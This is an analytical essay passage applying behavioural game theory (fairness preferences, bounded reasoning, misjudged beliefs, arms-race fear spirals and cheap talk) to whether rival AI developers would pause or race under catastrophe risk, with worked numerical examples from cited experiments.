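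The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it that way; if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 60 to 80 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and only 3 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income.

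The formula accounts for the rejections. A responder who accepts a share s of less than half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), which is negative when s is below α/(1 + 2α). A responder with an α of 0.5 therefore rejects any share below a quarter, and one with an α of 1 rejects any share below a third.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for α, the weight on being behind, and 0.33 for β, the weight on being ahead. The estimates vary a lot, and they don't support the assumption that being behind always matters more. When researchers estimated both, α was larger only about 40 per cent of the time.

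### Fairness in the two-developer example

When one developer builds and the other pauses, their average payoffs differ by (1 − 10r) − (−1 − 8r), or 2(1 − r). With fairness included, building alone is worth 1 − 10r − 2β(1 − r), and pausing alone is worth −1 − 8r − 2α(1 − r). If both pause or both build, their average payoffs are equal, so fairness doesn't change the value of either outcome.

At r = 0.05 the gap is 1.9, so building alone is worth 0.5 − 1.9β. When β is more than about 0.26, this is below zero, the payoff from mutual pausing. Pausing is then the best reply to a pause, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The average β that Nunnari and Pozzi report is above this cutoff, but the median of their raw estimates is 0.26, right at the cutoff.

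Both developers must clear the cutoff for β, because Fehr and Schmidt show that mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma when only one player is sufficiently fair-minded. To fit the ultimatum results, they suggest a population in which 30 per cent of people have a β of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25 and 40 per cent have 0.6. Two developers drawn at random from this population would both clear the cutoff 16 per cent of the time. If r were 0.053 instead of 0.05, the middle group would clear it too, and the figure would rise to 49 per cent. Because such a small change in r has such a large effect, fairness alone is not a reliable way to secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

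Turning the game into an assurance game also leaves the matter of confidence. With inequity aversion, the confidence threshold becomes

(1 − r)(1 + 2α) / [9r + 2(α + β)(1 − r)],

which reduces to the familiar (1 − r)/(9r) when α and β are zero.

| What the developer minds | r = 0.05 | r = 0.12 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never pauses | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Being ahead (β = 0.4) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
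| Being behind (α = 0.5) | Never pauses | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

As with the earlier flat penalties of 0.5, a dislike of being ahead lowers the threshold, while a dislike of being behind raises it because building protects a developer from being exploited. Together, the two motives move the threshold towards α/(α + β), which is 0.56 with these numbers. This makes cooperation easier at r = 0.05 and r = 0.12, where the threshold would otherwise be higher, but slightly harder at r = 0.20.

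The balance could easily be worse. Nunnari and Pozzi found that α tends to be higher, and β lower, when people interact strategically, as developers in a race do, than when they decide alone.

These calculations treat two builders as equals because each has the same chance of winning. But a race has a loser, and a developer may care about who actually ends up ahead. If so, building protects a developer less against being behind, and mutual building is worth a further (α + β)(1 − r) less to each. With both motives present, the threshold then falls to 0.80 at r = 0.05 and to 0.35 at r = 0.20. Fairness therefore helps or hurts at r = 0.20 depending on whether developers think losing an even race is fair.

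Taking turns also helps developers cooperate. Suppose a purely selfish developer moves first at r = 0.05, and its rival sees the move before responding. If the first developer builds, the rival builds too and each gets −0.45. Pausing gets it 0 if the rival is fair-minded enough to pause too, and −1.4 otherwise. It should pause if it is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will do the same. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which players who moved first cooperated much more often than players who chose at the same time.

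### Was the pause a choice?

Inequity aversion concerns results, but people also respond to one another's motives. In Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, players like to help those who mean them well and to hurt those who mean them harm. A player's kindness depends on what the player gives the other compared with what the player could have given. It is positive if the other gets more than an equitable payoff, roughly the midpoint of the available range, and negative if the other gets less. Each player's utility is

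own payoff + (kindness expected from the other) × (1 + own kindness).

Rabin works through a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators get 4X each, defectors get X each, and a lone defector gets 6X while the cooperator gets nothing. If both expect cooperation, each rates the other's kindness at ½. Cooperating is then worth 4X + ½ × 1½ and defecting is worth 6X + ½ × ½, so cooperating is better only when X is below ¼. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for any X, because each player sees the other as hostile and is content to be hostile back.

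The size of X matters in Rabin's model because the rewards of kindness stay the same while the payoffs grow. Large enough stakes therefore outweigh fairness entirely, whereas multiplying every payoff in the two-developer example by ten would leave the Fehr–Schmidt thresholds unchanged. Rabin warns that there was little evidence on large stakes. The Indonesian result suggests that fairness survives when stakes rise to three months' income, but AI developers are competing for far more.

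Rabin's model also implies that players feel no goodwill toward someone who was forced to cooperate, so if the second player has no option but to cooperate, the first player always defects. An experiment by Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, supports a milder version of this. Responders in an ultimatum game knew whether the proposer or a random device had set the offer. Some rejected unequal offers in both cases, but responders demanded more when the proposer had set the offer.

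A developer that stops because it has run out of chips should therefore expect less in return than one that could have carried on. Similarly, a legal minimum for testing can halt the decline that partial matching causes, but rivals have little reason to see compliance as generous and respond by doing more than the law requires.

### Who slows down, and by how much?

Two identical developers can treat each other fairly by doing the same thing, but a leader and a laggard first have to agree on what should be the same. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and the two want to divide twelve months of delay between them. Each month of delay costs the leader $300 million and the laggard $100 million.

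| What they equalise | Leader's delay and cost | Laggard's delay and cost | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months, $1.8bn | 6 months, $0.6bn | 6 months |
| Cost | 3 months, $0.9bn | 9 months, $0.9bn | 12 months |
| Final position | 9 months, $2.7bn | 3 months, $0.3bn | None |

Equal delay and equal cost are both equal treatment in a sense. The leader can object that equal delay costs it three times as much as it costs the laggard, and the laggard can object that equal cost doubles the gap between them. They could also agree to freeze the ranking, which is the same as equal delay if both advance at the same speed. But if the laggard had been catching up, equal delay would only postpone when it draws level, while a frozen ranking would prevent it from doing so.

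People in such disputes tend to think the rule that favors them is the fairest, and they usually think so sincerely. In one experiment, people judged $35.24 to be fair pay for work they had done themselves and $30.29 for the same work done by someone else. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several experiments, including some in which people played plaintiff and defendant in the same legal dispute. It concludes that self-serving judgments of fairness cause negotiations to fail, and that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. It also documents the bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who failed to settle went through a simulated strike that cost both sides money, and the strikes lasted longer when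 the two sides were more biased.

Babcock and Loewenstein report that correcting the bias reduces failed negotiations. Developers might get a similar benefit by agreeing on a rule well before it takes effect, when none of them can be sure who will lead.

Experiments with unequal players suggest who would hold back. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, pooled 24 public goods experiments where some players started with more tokens than others. Equal groups contributed 58.6 per cent of their tokens, and unequal groups 45.6 per cent. Within the unequal groups, the poor gave 55.3 per cent and the rich 43.2 per cent. This gap between rich and poor was about 4 percentage points where inequality was low and about 20 where it was high, nearly all because the rich gave less.

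Fehr and Schmidt had predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain among unequal players, and the totals fit that prediction. But people who dislike unequal payoffs should give a larger share when they are rich, since that narrows the gap, and the rich players gave a smaller one. Suchon and Théroude suggest that players instead try to match the share that others give, and that the rich fall short because each percentage point takes more tokens from them. Players may also judge fairness in their own favour. At the average rates, a player with 30 tokens gives 13 and a player with 10 gives between 5 and 6, so the rich player can claim to give more than twice as much, while the poor player can claim to make the greater sacrifice. If developers behave similarly, the leader will probably show proportionally less restraint.

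*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that when the risk is low enough, the leader, the developer with better odds of winning, can prefer a race to a mutual pause. In the two-developer example at r = 0.05, this happens once the leader's chance of winning exceeds 74 per cent. A little inequity aversion would reverse this preference. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.12 more to the leader than pausing, and a β of just over 0.1 cancels out that difference.

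Perhaps the developer that is behind should pause first, because it has less chance of winning and so gives up less. *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues for pausing from behind, but it now opens with a note expressing doubt about its model, partly because a short pause seems too little to make AI safe.

A pause mostly divides up losses, and people share losses differently from gains. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) combined 33 studies and found that people who could impose any split they liked were more generous with losses than with gains, but that responders in ultimatum games also demanded more when losses were at stake. Developers negotiating a pause may therefore offer better terms than they would when dividing profits and still fail to satisfy each other.

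### When competition leaves no room for fairness

There is good reason to doubt that fairness matters in a race, because people who share money fairly in an ultimatum game behave quite differently in a market. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds, the winning proposers in each of four countries were offering the responder almost all the money.

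Fehr and Schmidt show that inequity-averse people would do this however strongly they dislike inequality. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, because someone else will make the winning offer, so each might as well try to be on the better side of it. When responders compete instead, one who will accept anything is enough to make the others accept very little.

In a four-player public goods game where each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, if even one player is not bothered enough by earning more than the others, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. Even players who strongly dislike inequality will not contribute, because doing so would leave them further behind. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of players gave nothing in the final round.

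Two developers can avoid inequality by both pausing. If there are four and one is certain to build, the other three can't avoid inequality by pausing, and if they are fair-minded, their dislike of being behind gives them another reason to race. A fairness-based agreement therefore has to include every developer with a realistic chance of winning, or at least every such developer that cares little about fairness.

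Fehr and Schmidt also conclude that fairness survives competition only if someone on the losing side can destroy part of the winner's gain and so make the result more equal. They therefore expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, because a worker who feels cheated can put in less effort after being hired, while a customer has no such option. AI developers depend heavily on their researchers, who could withhold effort from an employer that broke a pause they thought fair. Rival developers would need their own way to make breaking the agreement less profitable.

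## Errors and limited reasoning about what a rival will do

Conditional cooperation and fairness affect what developers want. A developer that knows what it wants can still choose the worse option by mistake or misjudge what its rival will do. Economists model these two errors separately, and either can determine whether the two developers pause.

### Choosing the better option most of the time

In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but not always, and everyone correctly allows for everyone else's errors. The idea comes from McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In the usual "logit" version, a developer's probability of pausing is

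e^(λ × value of pausing) / [e^(λ × value of pausing) + e^(λ × value of building)].

Lambda (λ) is the precision of a developer's choice between two options. At λ = 0, the developer picks either option with equal probability, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing the better one. For any λ above 0, mistakes are less likely when the options differ more in value. At λ = 1, the developer picks an option worth one unit more 73 per cent of the time. At λ = 5, it does so 99 per cent of the time, but only 73 per cent of the time if the better option is worth just 0.2 units more.

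In the two-developer example, if the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 9rp − (1 − r) more than building. The developers are identical, so in equilibrium both pause with the same probability, which must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[9rp − (1 − r)])).

The table gives the solutions. Where it shows two, either can persist, depending on what the developers expect of each other.

| Precision | r = 0.05 | r = 0.12 | r = 0.20 |
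|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 or 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.99 or 0.00 | 1.00 or 0.00 |

At r = 0.05 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so every pause is a mistake. At a precision of 1, each developer pauses 31 per cent of the time, but both pause together only about 9 per cent of the time. This cooperation disappears as developers make fewer errors.

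In an assurance game, errors can destroy cooperation that perfect reasoners would maintain. Suppose that at r = 0.12 each developer is sure the other will pause. Pausing is then better by only 0.2, so with a precision of 5 each still builds 27 per cent of the time. The resulting pausing rate of 73 per cent is below the confidence threshold of 0.81, so building becomes the better choice. As each responds to the other, the pausing rate falls to 39 per cent, then 9 per cent, and settles near 1 per cent.

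The earlier estimate that the agreement at r = 0.12 could survive mistakes up to 19 per cent of the time was based on a fixed error rate. If developers instead make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, each mistake makes the rival less reliable, which makes the next mistake less damaging to whoever makes it and so more likely. Mutual pausing then survives only at precisions above about 20, where each developer builds by mistake less than about 5 per cent of the time.

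At r = 0.20, if a rival is certain to pause, pausing is better than racing by a full unit, so developers with the same precision of 5 hardly ever make mistakes and the agreement holds. If the developers instead start out expecting a race, they keep racing. The dividing line is a pausing rate of about 40 per cent.

Developers that made slightly more mistakes would do better here. At a precision of 3, the race is no longer an equilibrium at r = 0.20. A developer that is certain its rival will build still pauses 8 per cent of the time by mistake. This makes the rival slightly more willing to pause, and each increase prompts another until both pause 93 per cent of the time. But the rise is slow, and both still pause less than 25 per cent of the time after ten rounds if each keeps responding to the other's latest pausing rate.

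### How many steps ahead do people think?

Level-k reasoning, which goes back to work by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson in the 1990s, drops the assumption in quantal response equilibrium that players predict one another correctly on average. A level-0 player doesn't think about the rival and is usually assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

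The standard evidence comes from a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, and a level-2 player, expecting 33, picks 22. If everyone repeated this reasoning without limit, they would all pick 0, the only equilibrium.

People stop much earlier, with group averages typically between 20 and 35, according to *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004). The paper's model differs from level-k in that each player expects a mixture of all the simpler types, in the right proportions. Each player still assumes that nobody else thinks as many steps ahead. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so only its average has to be estimated. With an average of 1.5, about 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per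 cent take two and the rest take more. A two-step player in the guessing game then expects an average of 40 and picks 27.

| Who played the guessing game | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

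There were only 20 chief executives, so their average number of steps could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8. In another version of the game, players took roughly twice as many steps when the prize was four times as large, which suggests that people think harder when the prize is larger. Camerer and colleagues also estimated the average number of steps in each of 60 other games, and the median of those averages was 1.55.

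### What shallow reasoners do in the two-developer example

A level-1 developer expects its rival to pause half the time. At r = 0.20, pausing is worth −1.3 on average and building −1.4, so it pauses. At r = 0.12, pausing is worth −0.98 and building −0.64, so it builds. The developer switches at r = 2/11, or about 0.18, where the confidence threshold equals one half.

Higher levels make the same choice as level 1. If level 1 pauses, level 2's best reply is to pause too, and the same holds for building. With an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts that developers pause 89 per cent of the time at r = 0.20 but only 11 per cent at r = 0.12. Those who pause at r = 0.12 are all players who choose at random.

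Between 0.10 and 0.18, then, mutual pausing is an equilibrium, but shallow reasoners do not reach it however many steps they take. A perfectly informed newcomer would also build, because building is the better choice against a population that pauses 11 per cent of the time.

The logit model gives the same dividing line. McKelvey and Palfrey show that, in almost every game, tracing the model's solution from random choice as errors shrink towards zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In the two-developer example, this is mutual pausing above 2/11 and mutual building below it. Game theorists call the selected equilibrium "risk-dominant", meaning that in a game like this it is the better bet for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to pause or build. Camerer and colleagues report that people in two-player coordination experiments tend to choose the risk-dominant option, even when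 another equilibrium would be better for everyone.

A mechanism that lowers the threshold below one half can therefore have a large effect. The earlier penalty of 0.4 on building lowers it that far at r = 0.12. At a precision of 5, the penalty raises the pausing rate from about 1 per cent to about 93 per cent, and no racing solution remains. It also makes developers at every reasoning level from 1 upwards pause.

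More developers make the problem worse. In a three-player assurance game, a player who expects the two others to choose at random thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will not cooperate. Camerer and colleagues use this to explain why larger groups more often end up in the worse equilibrium. If the two-developer example had three developers with equal chances in any race, level-1 developers would pause only when r was above 0.29, and with four developers, only when r was above 0.42.

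All these results depend on what the simplest player, level 0, is assumed to do. If level 0 builds, every higher level builds too, because building is always the best reply to building. This holds at r = 0.20 and even at r = 0.90. If level 0 pauses, every level pauses whenever r is above 0.10. A developer that assumes companies race by default will therefore race too, however many steps ahead it reasons.

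### Failing to ask why a rival paused

A developer may also see its rival's move correctly but learn too little from it about what the rival knows. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner overpays because it doesn't consider why everyone else bid less.

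Their introductory example is a used car priced at $1,000. The seller knows whether it is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a "peach", worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The buyer thinks each is equally likely. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer ignores what the seller's willingness to sell reveals, values the car at $1,500 and buys a lemon. The parameter χ (chi) measures cursedness, from 0 for a rational player to 1 for a fully cursed one. A buyer with a given χ values the car at $1,500 × χ and buys if χ is above two-thirds.

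A pause can carry information in the same way. Suppose one developer's tests reveal whether r is 0.12 or 0.05, each equally likely beforehand, and it pauses only if r is 0.12. Its rival sees the pause but not the test results. A rational rival concludes that r is 0.12 and pauses. A fully cursed rival still estimates r at the average, 0.085, so building alone looks worth 0.15 to it. In general, the rival's estimate after seeing the pause is 0.12 − 0.035χ, and it builds if χ is above 0.57. If only one test in five found the higher risk, the cutoff would fall to 0.36, because the rival would have thought the higher risk less likely before seeing the pause.

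The first developer may anticipate this. Pausing is then its better choice only if it is at least 81 per cent confident that its rival will work out why it paused and act on that. Otherwise it should build, even though it knows from its own tests that r is 0.12. Publishing the test results along with the pause would remove the problem, since the rival would no longer have to infer the reason for it.

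In the experiments that Eyster and Rabin examined, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than full rationality, with one exception. They also apply the model to politicians who can reveal or hide damaging facts. Rational voters would assume the worst of a politician who stayed silent, so every politician would have to disclose. The model predicts that cursed voters don't assume the worst, and an earlier experiment on disclosure supports this. A developer that publishes no safety results might likewise attract less suspicion than it deserves.

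People may be better at learning from a pause that has already happened than from one they have to imagine. Cohen and Li (2025) modify the model so that players draw inferences from events they observe but neglect information from hypothetical ones. On this account, a rival that sees a developer pause would ask why. The danger is greater when both must decide at the same time, because each then has to imagine the other pausing and work out what that would mean.

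### How well do the models fit what people do?

Errors explain some of the giving in public goods games. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) shows that if a selfish player would contribute nothing, logit errors alone produce an average contribution between zero and half the player's money. Players can't give less than nothing, so their errors look like generosity. The model also predicts more giving when each contributed token returns more to the giver, since mistakes then lose the giver less money. Experiments show this pattern, although the Nash equilibrium stays at zero.

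Errors can't explain everything, though. When each token returned 0.3 to every player, average contributions rose from 6 per cent in groups of 4 to 23 per cent in groups of 10 and 58 per cent in groups of 40. If errors were the only cause, group size would have no effect and average contributions would never exceed 50 per cent. Anderson and colleagues therefore add altruism, and estimate that players value a dollar for someone else at about 7 cents of their own. This hardly matters in a group of 4, but in a group of 40 each token benefits 39 other people. Giving everything then becomes the best choice, even for a player who makes no errors. The explanation is incomplete, because group size had no such effect when each token returned 0.75. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, likewise attribute excess contributions to random variation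 and a few altruists.

The model may also explain why contributions decline. Players who start by contributing about half and move unsteadily towards whatever pays better will drift down to the logit equilibrium. This resembles the learning explanation that Burton-Chellew and West favour.

Coordination experiments are closer to an assurance game. In the two-player minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort and receives the lower of the two efforts minus a cost c per unit of their own. If c is between 0 and 1, any effort level that both players choose is an equilibrium. Raising effort slightly increases a player's expected payoff only if the chance that the other player has chosen a higher effort exceeds c, so c acts as a confidence threshold. *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) compared costs of 0.25 and 0.75. The equilibria are the same at both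 costs, but people chose lower efforts at the higher cost. Myung and Romero (2013) describe efforts in that experiment as gradually rising over time when the cost was 0.25. A similar difference should appear between developers at r = 0.20 and those at r = 0.12, where the threshold is nearly twice as high.

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports the same sensitivity to payoffs in games that people played only once. In each game, behaviour was close to the Nash prediction under one set of payoffs but far from it when the payoffs changed. An agreement's success under one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence that it would work under another, even if the agreement remains an equilibrium.

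Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more players would have earned by choosing their best reply to the cognitive hierarchy model's forecasts. Across five sets of games, the gain was between 17 and 71 per cent of what players could have gained by knowing exactly how others would play. Using Nash equilibrium forecasts instead would have gained them about half as much, and in one set it would have lost them money.

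The model predicted poorly in three games where many people chose the equilibrium strategy although no number of thinking steps leads to it. Mutual pausing at r = 0.12 is this kind of equilibrium, so the prediction of 11 per cent may be too pessimistic. The prediction also applies to a first encounter between people who haven't talked, but AI developers have been watching and talking to one another for years.

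### Can these models explain anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in any single game if researchers can choose any distribution of errors. This holds even if the errors must be independent across options, or if they must follow the same distribution for each option. The logit version imposes both conditions and so rules out more, but Haile and colleagues warn that it may still rule out little in a symmetric game with two players and two options.

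The two-developer example is such a game. At r = 0.05, the model can match any pausing rate below 50 per cent with some value of precision. At r = 0.20, only rates between 44 and 50 per cent are impossible. A good fit at one value of r would therefore provide almost no evidence for the model.

A better test is to estimate the precision in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another. But researchers have often estimated a new precision for each set of payoffs, and those who kept it fixed have had mixed results. Goeree and Holt used the error rate from their two-player games to predict behaviour in other games. The cognitive hierarchy model also does fairly well on this test. An average number of steps of reasoning estimated from four sets of games predicted behaviour in the fifth almost as accurately as an average fitted to the fifth set itself.

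A laboratory estimate of precision would be hard to apply to AI developers because it depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by ten. The precisions of 1 and 5 in the example are illustrations, but the dividing line at 2/11 doesn't depend on λ.

Level-k models give the modeller a different freedom, to choose what level-0 players do. Crawford and Iriberri had explained behaviour in hide-and-seek games by assuming that level-0 players favour options that stand out. Wolff (2017) measured in four experiments which options stand out to people, and the model no longer explained the behaviour when level 0 was based on any of these measures. Assuming that level 0 chooses at random is similarly questionable for AI developers, because their first guess about a rival probably comes from its record and public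 commitments. At r = 0.12, if that first guess put the chance of a pause above 81 per cent, level-1 developers would pause, and so would developers at every higher level.

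## Misjudging what rivals believe

A developer's prediction of what a rival will do depends partly on what it thinks the rival believes. Economists call a belief about someone else's belief a second-order belief. When these beliefs are wrong, cooperation can fail even between developers that agree about the danger and reason perfectly well.

Suppose both developers in the two-developer example put r, the chance that a hasty AI causes catastrophe, at 0.25. The confidence threshold is then 0.75/2.25, so each should pause if it is more than 33 per cent sure that the other will. But each thinks the other puts r at 0.08. A developer that puts r below 0.10 builds whatever its rival does, so each expects the other to build. Pausing alone would give a developer −3, while building gives it −2.25. Both therefore build and get −2.25, when they would have got 0 if both had paused.

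Experience wouldn't correct the mistake, because a worried rival that expects a race behaves just like one that thinks the risk is low.

Telling each developer the truth about the other may not be enough either. Suppose a go-between privately tells each one that the other puts r at 0.25, and neither knows about the other's conversation. Each still thinks its rival believes it is reckless, so it expects the rival to build in self-defence, and builds too. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes the same fear between states, where a leader who isn't hostile can't rule out that the opponent thinks he is. If the go-between spoke to both developers together, this fear would disappear, because each would know what the other had heard.

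### How common is the mistake?

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others don't. Some of the best evidence concerns climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would say the same. The average guess was too low in every country, though in one the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

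Some of this gap may come from people exaggerating their own generosity to an interviewer. But in a separate American sample, people who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than people who said no, which suggests that the answers partly reflect real behaviour. People who expected more of others were also more likely to say yes themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in their guess. That is close to the slope of 0.425 in Fischbacher and Gächter's contribution tables. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting a 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because generous people may assume that others are like them.

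Elites also misjudge what others believe. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2019) surveyed the American and Chinese publics, as well as political and intellectual elites, and found that every group underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. Support for climate policy rose when the researchers corrected people's estimates.

How long such corrections last is less certain. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed experiments on many subjects and found that accurate information usually corrects people's beliefs, but that large changes in behaviour appeared mostly in studies that measured it straight afterwards. In an encouraging exception from Saudi Arabia, most of the married men studied privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Months after researchers corrected the error, the men's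 wives were more likely to have applied for jobs outside the home.

AI developers differ from these groups in ways that could make them more or less likely to misjudge each other. Bursztyn and Yang found that people misjudge outsiders more than members of their own group, and a competitor is an outsider. But they also found that people tend to project their own views onto others, which should lead a worried developer to think its rivals are worried too. The surveys show that pluralistic ignorance is common, even among well-informed people, but they don't show that it occurs among developers.

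### How a few hostile rivals can start a race

A developer doesn't have to be badly wrong about its rival for restraint to collapse. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs a country c, which only that country knows. A country that builds alone also gains m, and one that is left unarmed loses d. If q is the probability that the rival builds, building is the better choice when

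c ≤ (1 − q)m + qd.

A country whose cost is below m builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström assume that such hostile countries are rare and that every other country would prefer no race.

Suppose a country's cost of building, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, m is 0.5 and d is 11. Then 5 per cent of countries are hostile. A 5 per cent chance of facing a hostile country leads any country with a cost below 1.025 to build, so about 10 per cent build. If countries expect 10 per cent to build, those with costs below about 1.6 will build, which raises the share to 16 per cent. The same reasoning then raises it to 22 per cent, and after fourteen such steps every country builds. This is the only equilibrium, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that neither country is hostile.

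The chain continues as long as each new group of builders is large enough to frighten the next group into building. Let F(c) be the share of countries with a cost of c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c) × d is at least c at every cost, every country arms, however small m is. The chain can break if few countries have low costs. In the numerical example, it would stop at once if no country had a cost between 0.5 and 1.025.

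The same reasoning applies to developers that disagree about r. A developer that expects its rival to pause with probability p should build if its own estimate of r is below 1/(1 + 9p). The table compares two ranges of estimates, with every value in a range equally likely. In both, 5 per cent of developers put r below 0.10 and build whatever they expect their rival to do.

| Share of developers that build | Estimates from 0.09 to 0.29 | Estimates from 0.0975 to 0.1475 |
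|---|---|---|
| Those that always build | 5% | 5% |
| After one step | 7% | 14% |
| After two steps | 9% | 35% |
| After three steps | 9% | 96% |
| In the end | 10% | 100% |

Restraint survives in the first case because few developers have estimates just above the 0.10 threshold. In the second case, nearly all are close enough that a little doubt changes their minds. Evidence that moved every estimate well above 0.10 would therefore help more than evidence that persuaded the last few optimists.

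Limited reasoning can slow the collapse. If people think only one or two steps ahead, the share who build would stop at 14 or 35 per cent in the second case, provided they start by believing that only the optimists build. But if they start by assuming rivals choose at random, more than half build straight away.

Baliga and Sjöström also show that the chain needs distrust on both sides. If everyone knows that one country's cost of arming is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither that country nor any rival that isn't hostile arms. A single developer whose caution nobody doubts could therefore, in principle, break the chain between itself and a rival.

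### Can talk repair it?

Countries can talk before they decide, but what they say is not binding and carries no penalty. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such talk should achieve little in a game like this, because every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. The same holds for the two developers. A developer that is going to build gains 1 − r if its rival pauses instead of building, which is 0.92 at r = 0.08, so it has a good reason to claim to be worried even though it plans to build.

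Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can still help rivals avoid arming. Each country says either "dove" or "hawk". The least hostile say "dove" and mean it, while the most hostile say "dove" so that they can arm against a trusting rival. Those in between, who care most about doing the same as their rival, say "hawk". If both countries say "hawk", each recognises the other as the in-between type and neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", only the most hostile arm.

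This works because the hawks leave the group that says "dove", and fear had spread through them from the most hostile countries to the least hostile. If hostile countries are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero. Some peaceful countries are still deceived, but too few to make trust a mistake. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of an insincere dove, because he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he didn't intend to keep.

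Real negotiators seem unlikely to settle on such an elaborate code, and ignoring what is said is always an equilibrium too. But talk had a large effect when Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a simplified version on 160 people, who each played once. Without messages, 22 of 40 people chose the aggressive option in one variant of the game, and 26 of 40 did in another, where fear should have spread to everyone. When pairs could exchange free-form messages first, only 3 of 40 chose it in each variant.

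The experiment is stronger evidence that talking reduces aggression than that fear doesn't spread. The difference between 22 and 26 wasn't statistically significant, but the payoffs made it a weak test. In the second version, the most peaceful players were indifferent between the two options if everyone else was aggressive, so they had no real reason to give in to fear. Messages had a larger effect than the theory predicts, so some of the players whose payoffs always favored aggression, about one in ten, may have held back too. People who can write freely may make promises and feel bound by them, which the model leaves out.

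Talk also can't help if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers that both put r at 0.05 would still build even if they understood each other perfectly.

### When the mistake is about progress

A developer can understand a rival's values but misjudge how far ahead the rival is. The best-known case is the "missile gap" of the 1950s, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that didn't exist. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", which he later admitted was a bluff. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of the missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*).

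Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. That is plausible, but the United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, four years after discovering that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Correcting the belief that started a race may not be enough to stop it once it is under way.

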